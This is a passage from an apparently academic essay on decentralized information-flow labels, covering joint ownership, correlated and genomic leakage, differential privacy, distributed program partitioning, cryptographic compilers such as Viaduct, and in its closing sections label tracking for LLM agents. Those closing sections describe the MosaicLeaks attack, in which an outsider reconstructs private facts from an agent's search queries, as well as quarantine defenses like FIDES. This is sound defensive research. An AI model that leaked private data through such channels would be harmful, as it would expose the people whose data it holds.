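Defenders of ownership can reply that labels are compatible with almost any of these rules. Stefan and colleagues' formulas already express the rule that any two of three partners must agree. Co-owners could lend their authority to a program that runs an auction and relabels the photo according to the result. A similar program could check a norm's conditions, such as whether Maya has agreed, before releasing anything. Chen and Chong's owned policies allow restrictions other than reader lists. On this view, people can use contextual integrity and Petronio's theory to choose a rule, then use labels to enforce it.

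The reply works for rules about when information may leave a system, but it does not cover Leo's duty to tell Maya afterwards or anything he remembers and repeats in person. Contextual norms cannot physically stop him from repeating it either, but they give Maya and their friends grounds to hold him to account.

The defenders' better argument is that somebody must be entitled to change a norm. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a research project description, gives the example of a classroom discussion board that enforces the privacy norms of education. Those norms shift as teaching moves online, and the software has to adapt. In a 2023 progress report on the project, CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum reported progress on enforcing norms and on how a context's purpose justifies them, but found that more work was needed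 on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

This gap is serious for parties who distrust one another. If a hospital and an insurer disagree about what the norms of medicine permit, someone has to decide, and in practice that may be whoever runs the software. The parties would then depend on a common judge, which the decentralized label model was designed to avoid. In that model, a label lists the people who can relax each restriction, so the parties at least know whose permission they need.

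But the claim that labels can enforce any agreement assumes that people have made one, and they often confide in each other without doing so. A system that records Maya and Leo has to label the recording before either has thought about it. Contextual norms are a sensible source for that first label because they reflect what people in that kind of relationship usually expect. Maya and Leo can still agree on a different label later.

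## Whether each owner's consent protects combined and correlated information

Maya and Leo both know that the recording concerns them, so a system can put both names on its label. But many releases affect someone whose name isn't on the label. The decentralized label model assumes that nobody is wronged if every principal releases only what it owns. This assumption works fairly well when a program computes a result from several people's data, but it fails when one person's data gives information about someone else who supplied none.

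### Combined data and the veto

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average blood pressure of 500 patients, each of whom owns the policy on their own reading. Under the join rule, the average carries all 500 policies and stays confidential until every patient consents. No patient has to trust the statistician or care what the other 499 agree to.

The same rule lets any one patient stop the publication. If each patient would agree with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 500 would agree less than 1% of the time. With 100 patients, all would agree only about 37% of the time. A patient whose reading barely changes the average has the same veto as someone whose data determines the whole result, because a label records who contributed but not how much. Publishing anything that a program later computes from the average also requires the consent of all 500 patients.

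In Myers and Liskov's bank, the totaller avoids this problem by acting for every customer. The patients could likewise grant their authority to a small program that computes averages. This would make publication practical, but the program could also release any patient's own reading. As with Preparer's release of the tax form, the label rules require the owners' consent but don't restrict which value is released.

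### Agreeing on what comes out

In *Decentralized Delimited Release*, Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2011) aim to close this gap. They point out that once the owner has authorized a release, Jif accepts both a program that reveals whether a guess matched a password and one that reveals the password itself. They use the term "information laundering" for abusing permission for one release to extract something else.

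They propose that each owner state which expressions may be released, which requires a different way of writing policies. A memory here is a complete assignment of values to a program's variables. For each level of observer, a principal's policy is an indistinguishability relation, which pairs the memories that the observer must not be able to tell apart. If outsiders may see only the variable z, the relation pairs any two memories with the same z, whatever the values of x and y. When several principals have policies, the system enforces the union of their relations, so observers must not be able to tell two memories apart if any principal's relation pairs them.

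An owner relaxes its policy with an escape hatch, which is an expression together with the level of observer who may learn its value. If p permits outsiders to learn x + y, they may now tell apart two memories with different sums, but not two memories with the same sum. Formally, let I_p be p's original relation for outsiders, and let Ind(E_p) pair the memories that give the same value to every expression p permits. The relaxed relation is

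D_p = I_p ∩ Ind(E_p).

With two principals p and q, a program is secure if, for all starting memories m1 and m2,

m1 (D_p ∪ D_q) m2 implies m1′ (I_p ∪ I_q) m2′,

where m1′ and m2′ are the memories after the program has finished.

Magazinius and colleagues illustrate this with two principals, p and q, who both want to hide x and y from outsiders, who can see z. Principal p permits the release of only the sum x + y. Principal q permits the release of x and y separately, which also reveals the sum. The sum is therefore all that both permit. One program runs `z := x + y`. Another overwrites x first, running `x := y; z := x + y`. The table shows the final value of z when each program starts with z = 0.

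| Starting values (x, y) | z := x + y | x := y; z := x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

Both starting memories have the sum 2, so p requires that outsiders be unable to distinguish them. The first program meets this requirement, but the second does not, because z ends up equal to twice y and p never agreed to reveal y. Both programs end by releasing an expression written x + y, and a check on the owners' authority alone would accept both.

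To enforce the definition, Magazinius and colleagues built a monitor that allows a release only if every owner has listed the expression and its value is the same as when the program started. If x starts at 0 and y at 2, the laundering program changes the sum from 2 to 4, so the monitor stops it. If both start at 1, overwriting x leaves the sum at 2, and the program finishes. The definition allows this difference because it compares only runs that finish, but anyone who sees the program finish can infer that x equalled y.

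The monitor also blocks some harmless programs. If one owner lists x and the other lists y, both are willing to reveal everything, but the monitor blocks the release of x + y because neither listed that expression. This restriction seems tolerable when the parties know in advance what they want to compute. In one of the prototype's scenarios, a web page merges a user's contact lists from two social networks, and each site permits the release of the merged list. If hostile code replaces one list with some other secret before the merge, the merged value no longer matches the one the sites permitted, and the program stops.

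Even when owners agree to release an expression, what people learn from its value depends on what they already know. If Alice and Bob publish the sum of their incomes, anyone who knows Alice's can subtract it and learn Bob's. Similarly, under the formal definition, if p protects only x and treats y as visible, then two memories that agree on y and on x + y must also agree on x. Permission to release the sum is then permission to release x, so the example needs both principals to protect both variables.

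Information that owners separately agree to publish can also reveal more when combined. Suppose that Alice earns 30,000, Bob 50,000 and Carla 40,000. Alice and Bob publish their total of 80,000, and Alice and Carla publish theirs of 70,000. An outsider cannot work out anyone's income from these two totals. Bob and Carla then publish their total of 90,000. The outsider can now add the first two totals and subtract the third to get 60,000, which is twice Alice's income. Alice had no veto over the third total because it included none of her data.

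### When one person's data reveals another's

An outsider may not need any figure that Bob helped to compute. Suppose that Bob's secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that Alice's bit equals his with probability 0.9. The bits might record whether each of them has caught an infection that is spreading through their household. Alice publishes her own bit. An observer who knows about the correlation can now guess Bob's correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. Measured in bits, the observer learns

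1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about an event of probability p. Alice has revealed a little over half of Bob's secret.

Alice's data carried no policy of Bob's, so the label rules allow its release. The release also satisfies noninterference with respect to Bob, because changing his bit while holding Alice's fixed leaves the output the same. But in the household the two bits tend to change together, so the observer can infer something about Bob's bit from the output.

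Additional releases of correlated information reveal more about Bob. If three people each have a bit that independently matches Bob's with probability 0.9, and all three publish, an observer who goes with the majority will be right about Bob's bit 97% of the time. Any one of those releases alone would have left a 10% chance of error.

Bordenabe and Smith (2016), in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, call this Dalenius leakage, after the statistician Tore Dalenius. His ideal for statistical databases was that access to the database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this ideal against every observer. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and an observer knows only that the broadcaster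 Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then lets the observer work out her height, even if she is not in it.

The proof works much like the sum of two incomes. Dwork and Naor scramble a sensitive fact with a key derived from the database's answers. The scrambled text is useless on its own, but an observer who also has the answers can reconstruct the key and recover the fact. Dwork and Naor concede that such an observer is arguably contrived, but they argue that the problem comes from the usefulness of the answers, because any useful answer can serve as a key.

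Dalenius probably never held the ideal named after him. In *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, Smith (2014) quotes Dalenius's 1977 paper to show that Dalenius wanted to discard the goal of eliminating disclosure. He proposed measuring how much is disclosed and weighing it against the benefit of the statistics. His approach is a more useful starting point for owners who have to decide what to release.

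*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) shows that correlated secrets matter for ordinary programs too, using the example of two users who have to change their passwords. Passwords are one letter, A, B or C, and each user starts with the same one on Facebook and Twitter. On Facebook, Lax picks a new letter at random and may get the old one again, while Strict has to pick a different letter, a rule many IT departments might well impose. An onlooker then learns one letter that is not the new password. This reveals nothing about Lax's Twitter password, but for Strict the letter is the unchanged Twitter password half the time, up from one in three for a blind guess. Strict's program never mentions Twitter, so inspecting the program alone would not uncover the leak.

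An owner who tries to be careful can make things worse for others. Smith compares two ways of releasing information about which of three people, two men and a woman, is the secret one. Release A emits one of two signals, and the first has probability 2/3 for either man and 1/4 for the woman. Release B emits one of three signals, and each person has a different pair of possible signals, both equally likely. If the three people are equally likely, an observer guesses the person correctly 47% of the time after A and 50% after B, so A looks safer. But the observer guesses the person's sex correctly 69% of the time after A and 67% after B, so A does more damage if some other secret depends on sex.

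Bordenabe and Smith prove that this connection is general. Considering every secret that might be correlated with the data amounts to considering every way an attacker might value partial knowledge of the data itself. According to a theorem that Smith traces to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s, one release never leaks more than another, whatever the attacker knows or wants, if and only if the first can be produced by processing the second's output. An owner who wants to be sure of protecting unknown third parties should therefore coarsen or blur the planned release rather than replace it with a different one that merely seems safer.

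### What relatives' genomes reveal

The clearest real case of one person's data revealing information about others comes from genetics. In March 2013, researchers put online the genome of HeLa cells, a laboratory line that descends from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks. They followed the usual practice, but her family objected. *Does family always matter?* (2013) quotes officials of the US National Institutes of Health, who warned that the data could reveal unwanted information about people "whose identity is widely known", meaning her relatives, who had supplied no data for that genome.

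Humbert and colleagues tried to measure the problem that same year in *Addressing the Concerns of the Lacks Family*. The extended version, *Quantifying Interdependent Risks in Genomic Privacy* (Humbert, Ayday and colleagues, 2017), has the fullest numbers. They look at positions in the genome where people commonly differ. A person has two copies of each position, and the position's value is the number of copies with the rarer variant (0, 1 or 2). A child receives one copy from each parent, and either of the parent's two copies is equally likely to be passed on. If the mother's value is 0 and the father's is 2, the child's must be 1. If both parents have 1, the child has 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

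The researchers took 11 members of a Utah family and hid one person's values at 81,899 positions on chromosome 1. They then revealed relatives' genomes and computed the probability of each hidden value. The error in the table is the average distance between the inferred and true values. The last column gives the share of positions that an attacker could guess with more than 90% confidence.

| Hidden genome | Relatives revealed | Error | Positions guessable |
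|---|---|---|---|
| Child | None | 0.489 | 20% |
| Child | One parent | 0.344 | 28% |
| Child | Both parents | 0.182 | 64% |
| Parent | None | 0.480 | 20% |
| Parent | Two children | 0.286 | 38% |
| Parent | Both of their own parents | 0.242 | 57% |
| Grandparent | None | 0.446 | 20% |
| Grandparent | One child | 0.322 | 28% |

An attacker can confidently guess 20% of a child's genome before any relative publishes theirs, because at many positions nearly everyone has the common variant. The harm from publication is therefore the increase. When both parents publish their genomes, the share more than triples. After that, publishing a sibling's genome adds nothing, since each child inherits independently. These results come from one family and one chromosome, but the laws of inheritance behind them are the same for everyone.

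Distant relatives' DNA reveals less about a person's health but can still identify the person. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) describes how investigators found a suspect by comparing crime scene DNA with profiles on GEDmatch, a public genealogy website, even though the closest identifiable relatives shared only a great-great-great-grandfather. According to an estimate in *Efficient Reconstruction of Stochastic Pedigrees* (2020), by 2020 the average American of European ancestry had a third cousin or closer relative in the database of MyHeritage, a company with about 3.7 million profiles. A review, *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population can match nearly anyone in that population to a third cousin. Refusing a DNA test therefore does little to prevent a person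 from being identified once enough relatives have taken one.

### Giving everyone affected a say

One response is to let everyone whom the data exposes own a policy on it. Bob would own a policy on Alice's bit, and a patient's relatives would own policies on the patient's genome. The label rules would not need to change, and nobody could publish the data without the consent of all these people.

Adding the affected people as owners only works if someone knows in advance who they are. In the databases, even third cousins can matter, and few people could list theirs. Such a list would also reveal who is related to whom. People may also discover correlations years after a release, when adding an owner no longer helps.

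Giving more people ownership of information also gives more people a veto over its release. Humbert, Ayday and colleagues (2014) note in *Reconciling Utility with Privacy in Genomics* that some people might oppose revealing any of their family's genomes. If relatives were co-owners, a patient who wanted to donate data to medical research would need permission from all of them. Terry Gross surely has no claim to a veto over statistics on Lithuanian women, although they reveal her height to someone who knows how it compares with the average. In her case, the person who disclosed that comparison bears most of the blame. Relatives have a stronger claim because their genomes are linked by inheritance, which is public knowledge and which they cannot keep secret. But it is hard to see why that claim should always outweigh the patient's interest in their own body.

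Sometimes even the patient's consent should not be necessary. *Clinicians' discretion to contact patients' at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk* discusses a hypothetical Australian patient, Cassie, who does not want her doctor to tell her sister Molly about a genetic risk. Australian guidelines let the doctor warn Molly anyway if this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to her life, health or safety. A label that made Cassie an owner with a veto would let her block the warning. The guidelines' rule is of the kind Nissenbaum describes, since it depends on who receives the information and why.

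A milder option is to inform people without giving anyone a veto. *KGP Meter* (2022) presents an online tool that shows people how sharing a genome would affect their relatives' privacy. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models protect other people's information, cites a three-step framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell: people must realise that information is flowing and recognise that others have a stake in it before they can respect that stake. The tool can help with the first two steps, but relatives still depend on the donor's goodwill for the third.

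### Limiting how much comes out

An owner can protect people it has never heard of by releasing less. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) proves that a release cannot leak more about a correlated secret than its capacity, which is the most it could leak about the data it draws on. This holds for every correlation, including undiscovered ones. If Alice releases one bit, an observer's chance of guessing any other secret in one try can at most double. In the household, that chance rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

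The bound is less comforting when the secret is small, because a single bit can be someone's whole diagnosis. Alice can lower it further by adding noise. Suppose that she reports her true bit with probability 3/4 and the opposite bit otherwise. Her report then matches Bob's bit with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70,

and the leakage about Bob falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.12. A researcher who collects thousands of such reports can still estimate how common the infection is, by correcting for the known rate of false answers. A doctor who needs to know whether Alice herself is infected gets a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

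Dwork and Naor recommend a guarantee of this kind, called differential privacy. It ensures that one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter often called the privacy budget. Alice's report satisfies it with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because each answer is at most three times as likely under one value of her bit as under the other.

Limiting what each record reveals does not limit what several related records reveal together. If three people whose bits match Bob's each add as much noise as Alice, the majority of their reports matches his bit 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single report. Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* reports an attack that exploits such correlations in data from Gowalla, a location-based social network. The researchers used people's social ties to infer their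 sensitive locations from differentially private answers, and concluded that the usual calculation adds too little noise when records are correlated.

*Genomic Data Sharing under Dependent Local Differential Privacy* (2021) gives an algorithm that accounts for correlations between relatives' genomes. It computes the largest privacy budget that a new donor may use at a given position, based on each relative's own budget and on what the family has already shared. This prevents a series of small releases from adding up to a large one. It also favours whoever shares first, because early donors can reduce how much later ones may share. A woman whose siblings have all shared their data might be allowed to reveal almost nothing about her own genome.

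### Agreeing on releases as a group

Alice, Bob and Carla could have prevented the exposure of Alice's income by deciding on all their publications together. Alice could have objected to publishing the combined figure for Bob and Carla, and the three might have published only the total of 120,000. Unlike separate consent to each release, joint agreement deals with harms that arise from the whole set of releases.

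Humbert and colleagues designed a mechanism of this kind for families in 2014. Each member sets a limit on how much an attacker may learn about that member. The mechanism then tries to obscure parts of the family's data so that every limit is met and as much as possible is preserved for research. In tests on real data, it met all the members' limits. Unlike a plain veto, it lets a cautious relative reduce what the others publish without necessarily stopping them.

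A relative who accepts no additional risk can still block almost everything. The family could override that person by a vote, but that would expose whoever loses. The agreement also binds only those who take part, so an estranged cousin can upload a genome the next day and invalidate the calculation. Whoever runs the calculation needs every member's genetic data and limits, so relatives who distrust one another would first have to find a party or machine they all trust with both.

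## Whether labels can be enforced without a machine that everyone trusts

Bob and Preparer need a machine they both trust, just as the relatives do. Myers and Liskov removed the program with power over every label, but they kept what they call a trusted execution platform. It consists of sound hardware, a trustworthy operating system, a reliable way to identify each user, and the checker that rejects programs that break the label rules.

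Only the software that reads a label can enforce it. If WebTax runs on a computer that Bob completely controls, Myers and Liskov write, "Bob will be able to steal the proprietary database". He could copy it from memory or install a checker that accepts everything.

Myers and Liskov left the problem of enforcing labels without a machine that everyone trusts to future work, which is a serious gap in a model for agents who distrust one another. When agents each run on their own hardware, an agent that sends out labeled data relies on the recipient's machine to enforce the label. The agents could all move to a third party's computer, but its operator could then read everyone's data. Myers and Liskov expected their labels to extend naturally to networks in which people trust different machines to different degrees.

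### Splitting one program between machines

A year later, Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues presented a method called secure program partitioning in *Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality* (2001). A programmer writes one labeled program as if for a single computer, and each principal signs a statement of which machines it trusts. The Jif/split compiler then divides the program into parts that run on different machines and exchange messages.

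Each machine h has a label C_h for the secrets it may hold and a label I_h for the principals who trust data that comes from it. The compiler may store data labeled L on h only if

C(L) ⊑ C_h and I_h ⊑ I(L),

where C(L) and I(L) are the confidentiality and integrity parts of L. In other words, the data's owners must trust h to keep it secret, and everyone who relies on the data must trust h not to corrupt it. Similar conditions determine where each statement may run.

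In the tax example, Bob's figures can stay on his machine and the database on Preparer's. But any statement that combines the two must run on a machine allowed to hold data labeled {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, and neither machine is. The compiler therefore finds no acceptable split and reports an error. A third machine would solve the problem if both parties trusted it with their secrets. Partitioning therefore doesn't require a machine that everybody trusts, but when a single statement combines several people's data in readable form, those people still need a machine they all trust.

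Zdancewic and colleagues use an example in which the problem is harder to see. Alice has two files and will give Bob one of them, but Bob doesn't want her to know which one he chose. Four machines might be available:

| Machine | Whose secrets it may hold | Who trusts the data it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A, owned by Alice | Alice's | Alice |
| B, owned by Bob | Bob's | Bob |
| T | Both | Alice |
| S | Both | Nobody |

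With only A and B, the files must stay on A and Bob's choice must stay on B. If B asked A for the chosen file, the request would reveal the choice. The compiler detects this leak, called a read channel, and rejects the program.

If T is available, the compiler can store both files there, where Alice can't observe the request. S can't store the original files because Alice doesn't trust it to return them unaltered. S can still hold copies if the programmer copies both files into temporary variables before the program reads Bob's choice. Both copies then go to S whatever Bob chose, so the transfer doesn't reveal his choice.

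The machines must also check messages while the program runs, because a dishonest machine can send any message. Alice agreed to release only one file, but Bob might try to get both by sending two requests at once. Jif/split prevents this with single-use tokens. A less trusted machine can return control to a more trusted one only by presenting its current token, and only at the point in the program that the token specifies.

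If a machine turns hostile, the only data at risk belongs to people who declared that they trusted it. When several hostile machines cooperate, a secret labeled L is safe unless

C(L) ⊑ the join of C_h over all the hostile machines.

If only A is hostile, Bob's secrets are safe. If B is hostile too, the guarantee no longer covers data that Alice and Bob own together, even if it is on an honest T.

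The method added modest overhead in small tests. A hundred of these file transfers took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.28 for a handwritten version. A 285-line tax program took about twice as long as its handwritten version, mainly because it sent more messages. Labels and other annotations made up 11–25% of the source text. The programs were too small to show how the method would work for a large organisation.

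*Secure Dynamic Program Repartitioning* (Hansen and Probst, 2005) identifies another limitation: the set of machines and the trust between the parties are fixed once the compiler has split the program. This suits parties with a lasting relationship, such as a hospital and its laboratory, better than agents that interact only once.

### Letting labels choose the cryptography

Cryptography can sometimes replace the missing third machine. Zdancewic and colleagues knew of methods that let Alice and Bob transfer the file using only their own two machines, but Jif's rules reject these methods because they rely on chance and leak small amounts of information.

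In *Viaduct*, Acay, Recto and colleagues (2021) built a compiler that can use such methods because it gives each one a label describing whom an attacker would have to control to defeat it. The compiler works out how much protection each piece of data and each computation needs, discards the methods that provide too little, and picks the combination it estimates to be most efficient.

A commitment lets Bob fix a hidden value now and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. A zero-knowledge proof lets him convince Alice that a statement about his secret is true without telling her anything else. In multiparty computation, several machines exchange scrambled data and learn only the final result. One version is secure even if participants cheat. A more efficient version, called semi-honest, assumes that they follow the protocol, though they may study everything they receive.

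If Alice and Bob each control one machine, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who can expose the data | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's machine works alone | Alice | Alice |
| Both machines keep copies and compare them | Either | Only both together |
| Bob commits to a value, or proves a result | Bob | Only both together |
| Multiparty computation, secure against cheating | Only both together | Only both together |
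| Multiparty computation, semi-honest | Either, by cheating | Either, by cheating |

*Using Replication and Partitioning to Build Secure Distributed Systems* (Zheng, Chong and colleagues, 2003) had already introduced copying to this line of work. Copying protects integrity but weakens secrecy, because the data can leak from each extra copy.

In one of Viaduct's test programs, Alice has five attempts to guess Bob's number. Bob's machine commits to the number at the start, so he can't change it after hearing a guess. The machine then sends a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, and Alice learns only whether her guess was right.

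Viaduct also enforces nonmalleable information flow, the restriction on declassification and endorsement that Cecchetti and colleagues proposed. Without it, the compiler could place a password check on the machine of the person trying to log in, and that machine could report a wrong password as correct.

### The millionaires' problem

Yao's millionaires' problem, the standard example of multiparty computation, shows how the labels determine the method. The Viaduct program by Ren and colleagues declares that Alice and Bob trust each other for integrity, and then runs through these steps:

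| Step | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's wealth, a | Alice | Alice |
| Read Bob's wealth, b | Bob | Bob |
| Compute w, which is true if a > b | Alice ∧ Bob | Alice ∨ Bob |
| Declassify w and show it to Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Declassify w and show it to Bob | Bob | Bob |

Suppose that Alice has 7 million dollars and Bob has 5 million. It is true that Alice has more than Bob, but at first neither of them may read the result of the comparison, because its label requires the consent of both. The first declassification removes Bob's restriction from the copy for Alice, and the second removes Alice's restriction from the copy for Bob. Alice learns that Bob has less than 7 million, and Bob learns that Alice has more than 5 million.

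Neither machine has enough authority to make the comparison alone, so the compiler must use multiparty computation. The opening declaration, a case of asymmetric delegation, means that the parties trust each other to follow the protocol, so the semi-honest version is secure enough. Without the declaration, the semi-honest version is suitable only for data that both parties may already see, so the comparison needs the version that withstands cheating.

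Neither version checks that Alice entered her real wealth. If Bob agreed to 20 comparisons, she could enter a different figure each time, halve the remaining range with every answer, and find his wealth to the exact dollar if it was below a million dollars. Bob needs a limit on the number of comparisons, like Alice's rule that he may have only one file, and somebody has to write that limit into the program.

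### How well Viaduct performed

Acay and colleagues tested Viaduct on 12 programs of 16 to 174 lines, including Battleship, rock-paper-scissors and two-round bidding. Each needed only 3 to 12 label annotations. Choosing the methods took less than three seconds for ten of the programs. The other two were versions of a program that groups data points into clusters, and the slower one took 29 seconds.

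For six programs, the researchers also measured how much time Viaduct saved by using cryptography only where the labels required it. The table compares Viaduct's versions with ones that ran everything as multiparty computation, using a common technique called Yao's garbled circuits. Times are in seconds, and the Viaduct columns show the versions it optimised for a fast local network.

| Program | All cryptographic, fast network | Viaduct, fast network | All cryptographic, slow network | Viaduct, slow network |
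|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric matching | 2.8 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Market concentration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Historical millionaires | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Clustering | 44.4 | 17.7 | 117.4 | 35.8 |
| Median of two lists | 12.8 | 0.7 | 35.4 | 31.7 |
| Two-round bidding | 17.8 | 3.1 | 184.5 | 155.5 |

In the historical version of the millionaires' problem, Alice and Bob compare the least wealth each has ever had. Each machine finds its owner's lowest figure by itself, and only the final comparison needs cryptography. This reduced the data exchanged from 3.1 to 0.005 megabytes.

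Viaduct's performance estimates were not always right. For the clustering program on a slow network, it chose the fully cryptographic version, which took more than three times as long as the version it had chosen for a fast network. A handwritten version of the same program, using the same cryptographic library, ran in 1.2 seconds on the fast network, compared with 17.7 for Viaduct's, because Viaduct's repeated intermediate work that the handwritten one did only once. For the other five programs, Viaduct's overhead over handwritten code was at most 150%.

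A more important gap in the tests is that the 2021 prototype could run semi-honest multiparty computation, but not the version that withstands cheating. Where Alice and Bob did not trust each other to follow the rules, the test programs used only copies, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which are enough for guessing games but not for computing on both parties' secrets at once. The timings are therefore little help in estimating how long joint computation would take between parties who might cheat, which is the case that matters most when agents distrust each other.

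### Poker without a dealer

In *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols*, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2005) used Jif to write a poker game for two players who distrust each other and have no trusted dealer. At about 4,500 lines, it was the largest program written at the time in a language that checks information flow.

Each player secretly chooses a random reordering of the deck and commits to it. The game applies both reorderings, so neither player controls the shuffle. The encryption scheme lets the players shuffle cards without decrypting them. After the game, the players reveal their keys and reorderings and check a log of all the messages for signs of cheating. Because of this check, a losing player can't keep their cards secret afterwards, though they could in an ordinary game.

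Encryption protects Alice's cards from Bob, whatever software he runs, so she doesn't need his machine to enforce her labels. The labels protect her cards from mistakes in her own program, such as sending her private key over the network. Dividing the work this way seems most promising for agents that each control their own hardware.

The main part of the program declassifies data at 14 points:

| What the program releases | Points | Why the release should be safe |
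|---|---|---|
| A public key and a public setting of the encryption scheme | 2 | They are meant to be public |
| Signatures, setup data and encrypted cards | 8 | The cryptography hides the underlying secrets |
| Whether drawing a card succeeded | 1 | It gives no details of any failure |
| The secret key and reordering | 3 | The game is over |

A reviewer can reasonably inspect 14 places in 4,500 lines. Jif treats a card and its encrypted form as equally secret, so the programmer has to declassify the encrypted form. As with passwords, Jif would also accept a release of the unencrypted secret, so the reviewer has to judge whether each release is safe.

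Jif also could not express that releasing a player's key is safe only after the game. Askarov and Sabelfeld added a flag, called a seal, that can change only once. Releasing the key opens the seal, and any later attempt to continue the game stops with an error.

The ordinary Java version took about 60 hours to write. Converting it to Jif took another 150, and making it run as separate programs for the two players took 80 more, not counting the time spent learning Jif. The conversion uncovered potential leaks in the Java version, where the type of error a player saw could depend on secret data. It also exposed a weakness in Jif, which relies on written descriptions of what Java's library routines do. The description of a standard routine for copying lists was wrong, so a program could copy secrets into a public list and still pass Jif's check.

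### What the parties still have to trust

The faulty description shows how much can depend on the checker. With Jif/split, each machine can compile its own part of the program, so nobody has to accept code that another party compiled. The machines' messages include a fingerprint of both the program and the trust declarations, so the machines can confirm that they all started from the same version. A bug in the compiler could still affect every machine that uses it.

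Acay, Gancher and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Synthesis of Distributed Cryptographic Applications*, address this risk with a security proof for a model of Viaduct's compilation process. They treat the original program as if a perfectly trustworthy third party ran it. For every attacker A on the distributed version, they prove that there is an attacker S on the original such that

outside(S with the original) = outside(A with the distributed version),

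where "outside" stands for everything that the surrounding world can observe. Splitting the program therefore gives attackers no new power. It doesn't make a careless program safe, though, because the distributed version faithfully preserves any excessive release in the original.

The proof assumes the cryptographic methods are perfect, and Acay and colleagues only sketch how to replace them with real ones. It also covers only programs that use public, trusted data to choose what to do next. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the timing of messages could learn secrets by watching which path the program takes. The parties still depend on the cryptographic methods and the software that implements them being sound. They also depend on one another to finish, because Viaduct doesn't try to stop a participant from quitting. Alice might get her answer and disconnect before Bob gets his.

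Multiparty computation also depends on assumptions about who will collude. The version that withstands cheating protects the inputs and intermediate results unless all the participants collude, so each participant only has to trust themselves. One cheating participant is enough to defeat the semi-honest version.

The parties need not agree about who might cheat. In *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust*, Sheff, van Renesse and Myers (2014) adapt decentralized labels to networks whose participants differ on who may lie or crash. In their example, Alice fears only Bob, while the other four participants fear that Alice may lie and that one of the four may crash. A standard protocol for reaching agreement quickly would need at least nine participants to satisfy them all, but the adapted one works with these five. Participants whose assumptions hold keep their guarantees even if another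 participant's assumptions prove wrong. The guarantees cover integrity and availability, and the paper leaves confidentiality to later work.

No protocol can control what recipients do with data they can read. Bob can repeat a labeled secret, and an agent that holds a decrypted file on its own hardware can ignore the file's label. Preparer is therefore safer keeping its database on machines it trusts and sending Bob only the finished form.

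## Whether labels can follow information through an agent that mixes what it reads

Even a machine that everyone trusts can enforce labels only if they are on the right data. Jif assigns labels by following a program step by step. If a program reads Alice's calendar into one variable and Bob's into another, then prints only the first, Jif's compiler can determine that the output needs only Alice's label. A compiler can't trace sources this way through an agent built on a large language model, because the agent collects calendars, emails and web pages into one long text, called its context, and the model computes every word it writes from that whole text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating sources inside a model as an open research problem.

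### Labeling an output with everything read

The safe fallback is to assume that every input influenced every output, so whatever the agent writes carries the join of all the labels in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the deliberately cautious default for agents that track labels.

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carla share an agent that arranges their meetings. Each of them lets one colleague see their calendar, so the three calendars carry these labels:

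{Alice: Alice, Bob}

{Bob: Bob, Carla}

{Carla: Carla, Alice}

| Calendars the agent has read | Who may read its output |
|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice, Bob |
| Alice's and Bob's | Bob |
| All three | Nobody |

After the agent reads the third calendar, it can't tell anyone when all three people are free. It also can't remind Alice of her own dentist's appointment or report that it has finished, because the fallback treats every sentence as if it depended on all three calendars. Reading more can't help, since each new source can only shorten the list of readers. In Jif, a meeting time computed from the three calendars would also have no readers, but the restriction would apply only to that value, so the program could still show Alice her appointment.

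An agent's search queries are outputs too. *Loose Lips* (2026) describes a project called MosaicLeaks, in which an outsider pieces together a company's private facts from a research agent's searches. The fallback would prevent this by barring the agent from searching the web once it had read a private file, but this would also end most of its research.

A more lenient rule would give an output only the labels of the inputs that seem to have influenced it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a system called RTBAS estimates that influence either from the model's attention (the internal weights it gives to different parts of a text) or by asking another model. If the estimate misses an influence, information leaks without its label, so owners who distrust one another would all have to trust the estimate.

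### Keeping restricted data away from the planner

An agent can often handle data without reading it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft on this idea. Its planner is the model that decides which tools to call. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can use to forward a document, for example, without reading it.

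If the next step depends on what the document contains, a quarantined model with no access to tools can read it and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES can give this narrow answer a less strict label than free text. The planner can also open the variable, but the planner then takes on the variable's label.

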